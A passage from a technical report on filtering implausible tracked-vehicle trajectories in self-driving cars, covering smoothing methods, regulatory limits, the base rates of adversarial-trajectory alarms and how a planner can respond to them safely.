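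More elaborate smoothing leaves very few implausible values in recordings. Li, Jiao and colleagues combined a Kalman filter with wavelet denoising, which separates a signal into slow and fast components and suppresses the fast ones. In the data on pairs of human-driven cars, 0.023% of accelerations and 0.019% of jerks were still implausible after smoothing. In the junction data, wavelet denoising reduced both shares to zero.

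A car on the road can't fully copy this, because a method that works on a complete recording can use positions from after the moment being smoothed. Thiemann and colleagues smoothed accelerations with weights that fall off over 4 s both before and after each moment. A self-driving car would have to wait for the later positions or use only earlier ones, which makes the smoothed track lag behind the real vehicle. Thiemann and colleagues also found that heavy smoothing of positions makes lane changes look longer than they are, which is a problem for a model that has to recognise a lane change from its first slight drift.

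### Limits in regulations and driving software

Regulations contain usable limits, but most of them describe how an automated car should drive itself, and human drivers are free to exceed them. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. When the driver fails to take over and the system has to stop the car, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, limits a passenger car's lane-keeping function to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and an average lateral jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second.

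The IEEE 2846 standard lists the aspects of other road users' behavior for which a developer must assume a reasonably foreseeable limit, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the numbers to the developer. These assumptions help a planner decide how much distance to keep, but they don't justify rejecting a measurement that exceeds them. If the car ahead brakes harder than the developer assumed, the assumption was wrong, and the planner needs that measurement immediately.

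The checks in open-source driving software also apply mostly to the self-driving car's own plan. Autoware's trajectory checker and planning validator, described at the start, both test the car's planned trajectory. Apollo's lattice planner, one of its methods for choosing a path, discards candidate paths whose acceleration, jerk or curvature exceeds set bounds. Autoware's tracker, which estimates the motion of other road users, sets no explicit limit on their acceleration or jerk.

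A tight limit is much easier to enforce on the planner's output than on tracked vehicles. The planner calculates its path, so the positions contain no measurement noise, and even a jerk limit of a few m/s³ need not cause false alarms. The same limit would flag nearly every tracked vehicle.

### Real emergencies

On a dry road, a car can brake at about 8 to 10 m/s², so a full emergency stop can exceed the −8 m/s² limit. If the driver reaches 8 m/s² in 0.3 s, the jerk is about 27 m/s³, well above the 15 m/s³ limit. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops in 0.1 s decelerates at about 139 m/s², more than twice the average acceleration in any of Schumann and colleagues' position-space attacks.

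Acceleration alone therefore can't separate a crash from a crude falsification, but the filter can often tell them apart from the next few positions. A crashed car stays where it stopped, whereas a track with one shifted position returns to its old course in the next frame. If the filter waits 0.3 s for more positions, a self-driving car moving at 15 m/s travels 4.5 m in that time, so the car should start responding to the possible crash while the filter is still checking.

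Limits fitted to recorded driving can still cause false alarms, because a dataset may contain too little unusual driving. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's data with independently recorded driving in Phoenix. In all three situations it examined (setting off at traffic lights, following another car and changing lanes), the Phoenix driving fell outside the range of behaviour in the Waymo data. A filter fitted to the Waymo data might flag some of this driving even without measurement noise.

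### How many alarms are real

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common attacks are. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the variability check flagged 88% of attacks and 27% of normal trajectories. At those rates, if 1 in 10,000 trajectories is an attack, the check would flag an average of 0.88 attacks and about 2,700 normal trajectories in every 10,000, so only about one alarm in 3,070 would be real.

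The assumed frequency of 1 adversarial trajectory in 10,000 is probably too high, since a car passes thousands of vehicles in a few days of city driving. If attacks are rarer, the share of alarms that are real falls almost proportionally. At the assumed frequency, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one normal trajectory in 11,000, for half the alarms to be real.

None of the raw recordings comes close to that. Even after smoothing, 0.019% of the jerk values for Lyft's pairs of human-driven cars are implausible, which could cause false alarms on up to 0.3% of two-second trajectories, or about 30 in 10,000. That would be far fewer than 2,700, but it requires offline smoothing, which would also hide some attacks.

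An alarm still multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. Eight independent alarms about the same vehicle would raise the odds from 1 in 10,000 to better than even. But alarms from consecutive frames are far from independent, because their histories overlap and a vehicle that is hard to track stays hard to track. A second alarm from a different sensor would be stronger evidence than another from the same track a tenth of a second later.

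### What the car should do about an alarm

At these rates, nearly every flagged object is a real vehicle with a noisy track, so the response must first be safe for that vehicle. Ignoring the track is the most dangerous option. With a false positive rate of 27%, the planner would ignore more than a quarter of normal traffic, and Sadeghi and colleagues' simulated planner crashed in a left turn after a single missed detection. Ignoring flagged tracks would also create a new attack, because someone who can add a little jitter to another car's measured position could make the filter delete that car.

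Smoothing the flagged track keeps the vehicle in view, but the measured benefit was modest and the delay it adds can be dangerous. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². Half a second later it has slowed to 11 m/s, but its average speed over the last second is 14 m/s. A three-second forecast based on that average places the car 9 m farther ahead than one based on its current speed. An emergency stop is the kind of motion that triggers the filter, so smoothing would add this delay when it does most harm.

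If the self-driving car slows down whenever the alarm goes off, an attacker who wants it to brake only has to set off the alarm and doesn't need to fool the prediction model. Even without an attacker, a car that braked for more than a quarter of the vehicles around it would be a hazard to the traffic behind.

A response to an alarm is worth making if the harm it causes is less than the harm it would prevent in a real case, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real. When only one alarm in 3,070 is real, hard braking isn't justified, but milder measures may be. The planner could keep the track at its measured position, stop using the track's estimated acceleration, and allow for a wider range of possible movements. It could then leave slightly more room where this is safe, and brake hard only if an independent sensor or the vehicle's actual approach confirms the danger. This response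 suits a noisy track, a real emergency and an attack, so the planner doesn't have to identify which caused the alarm.
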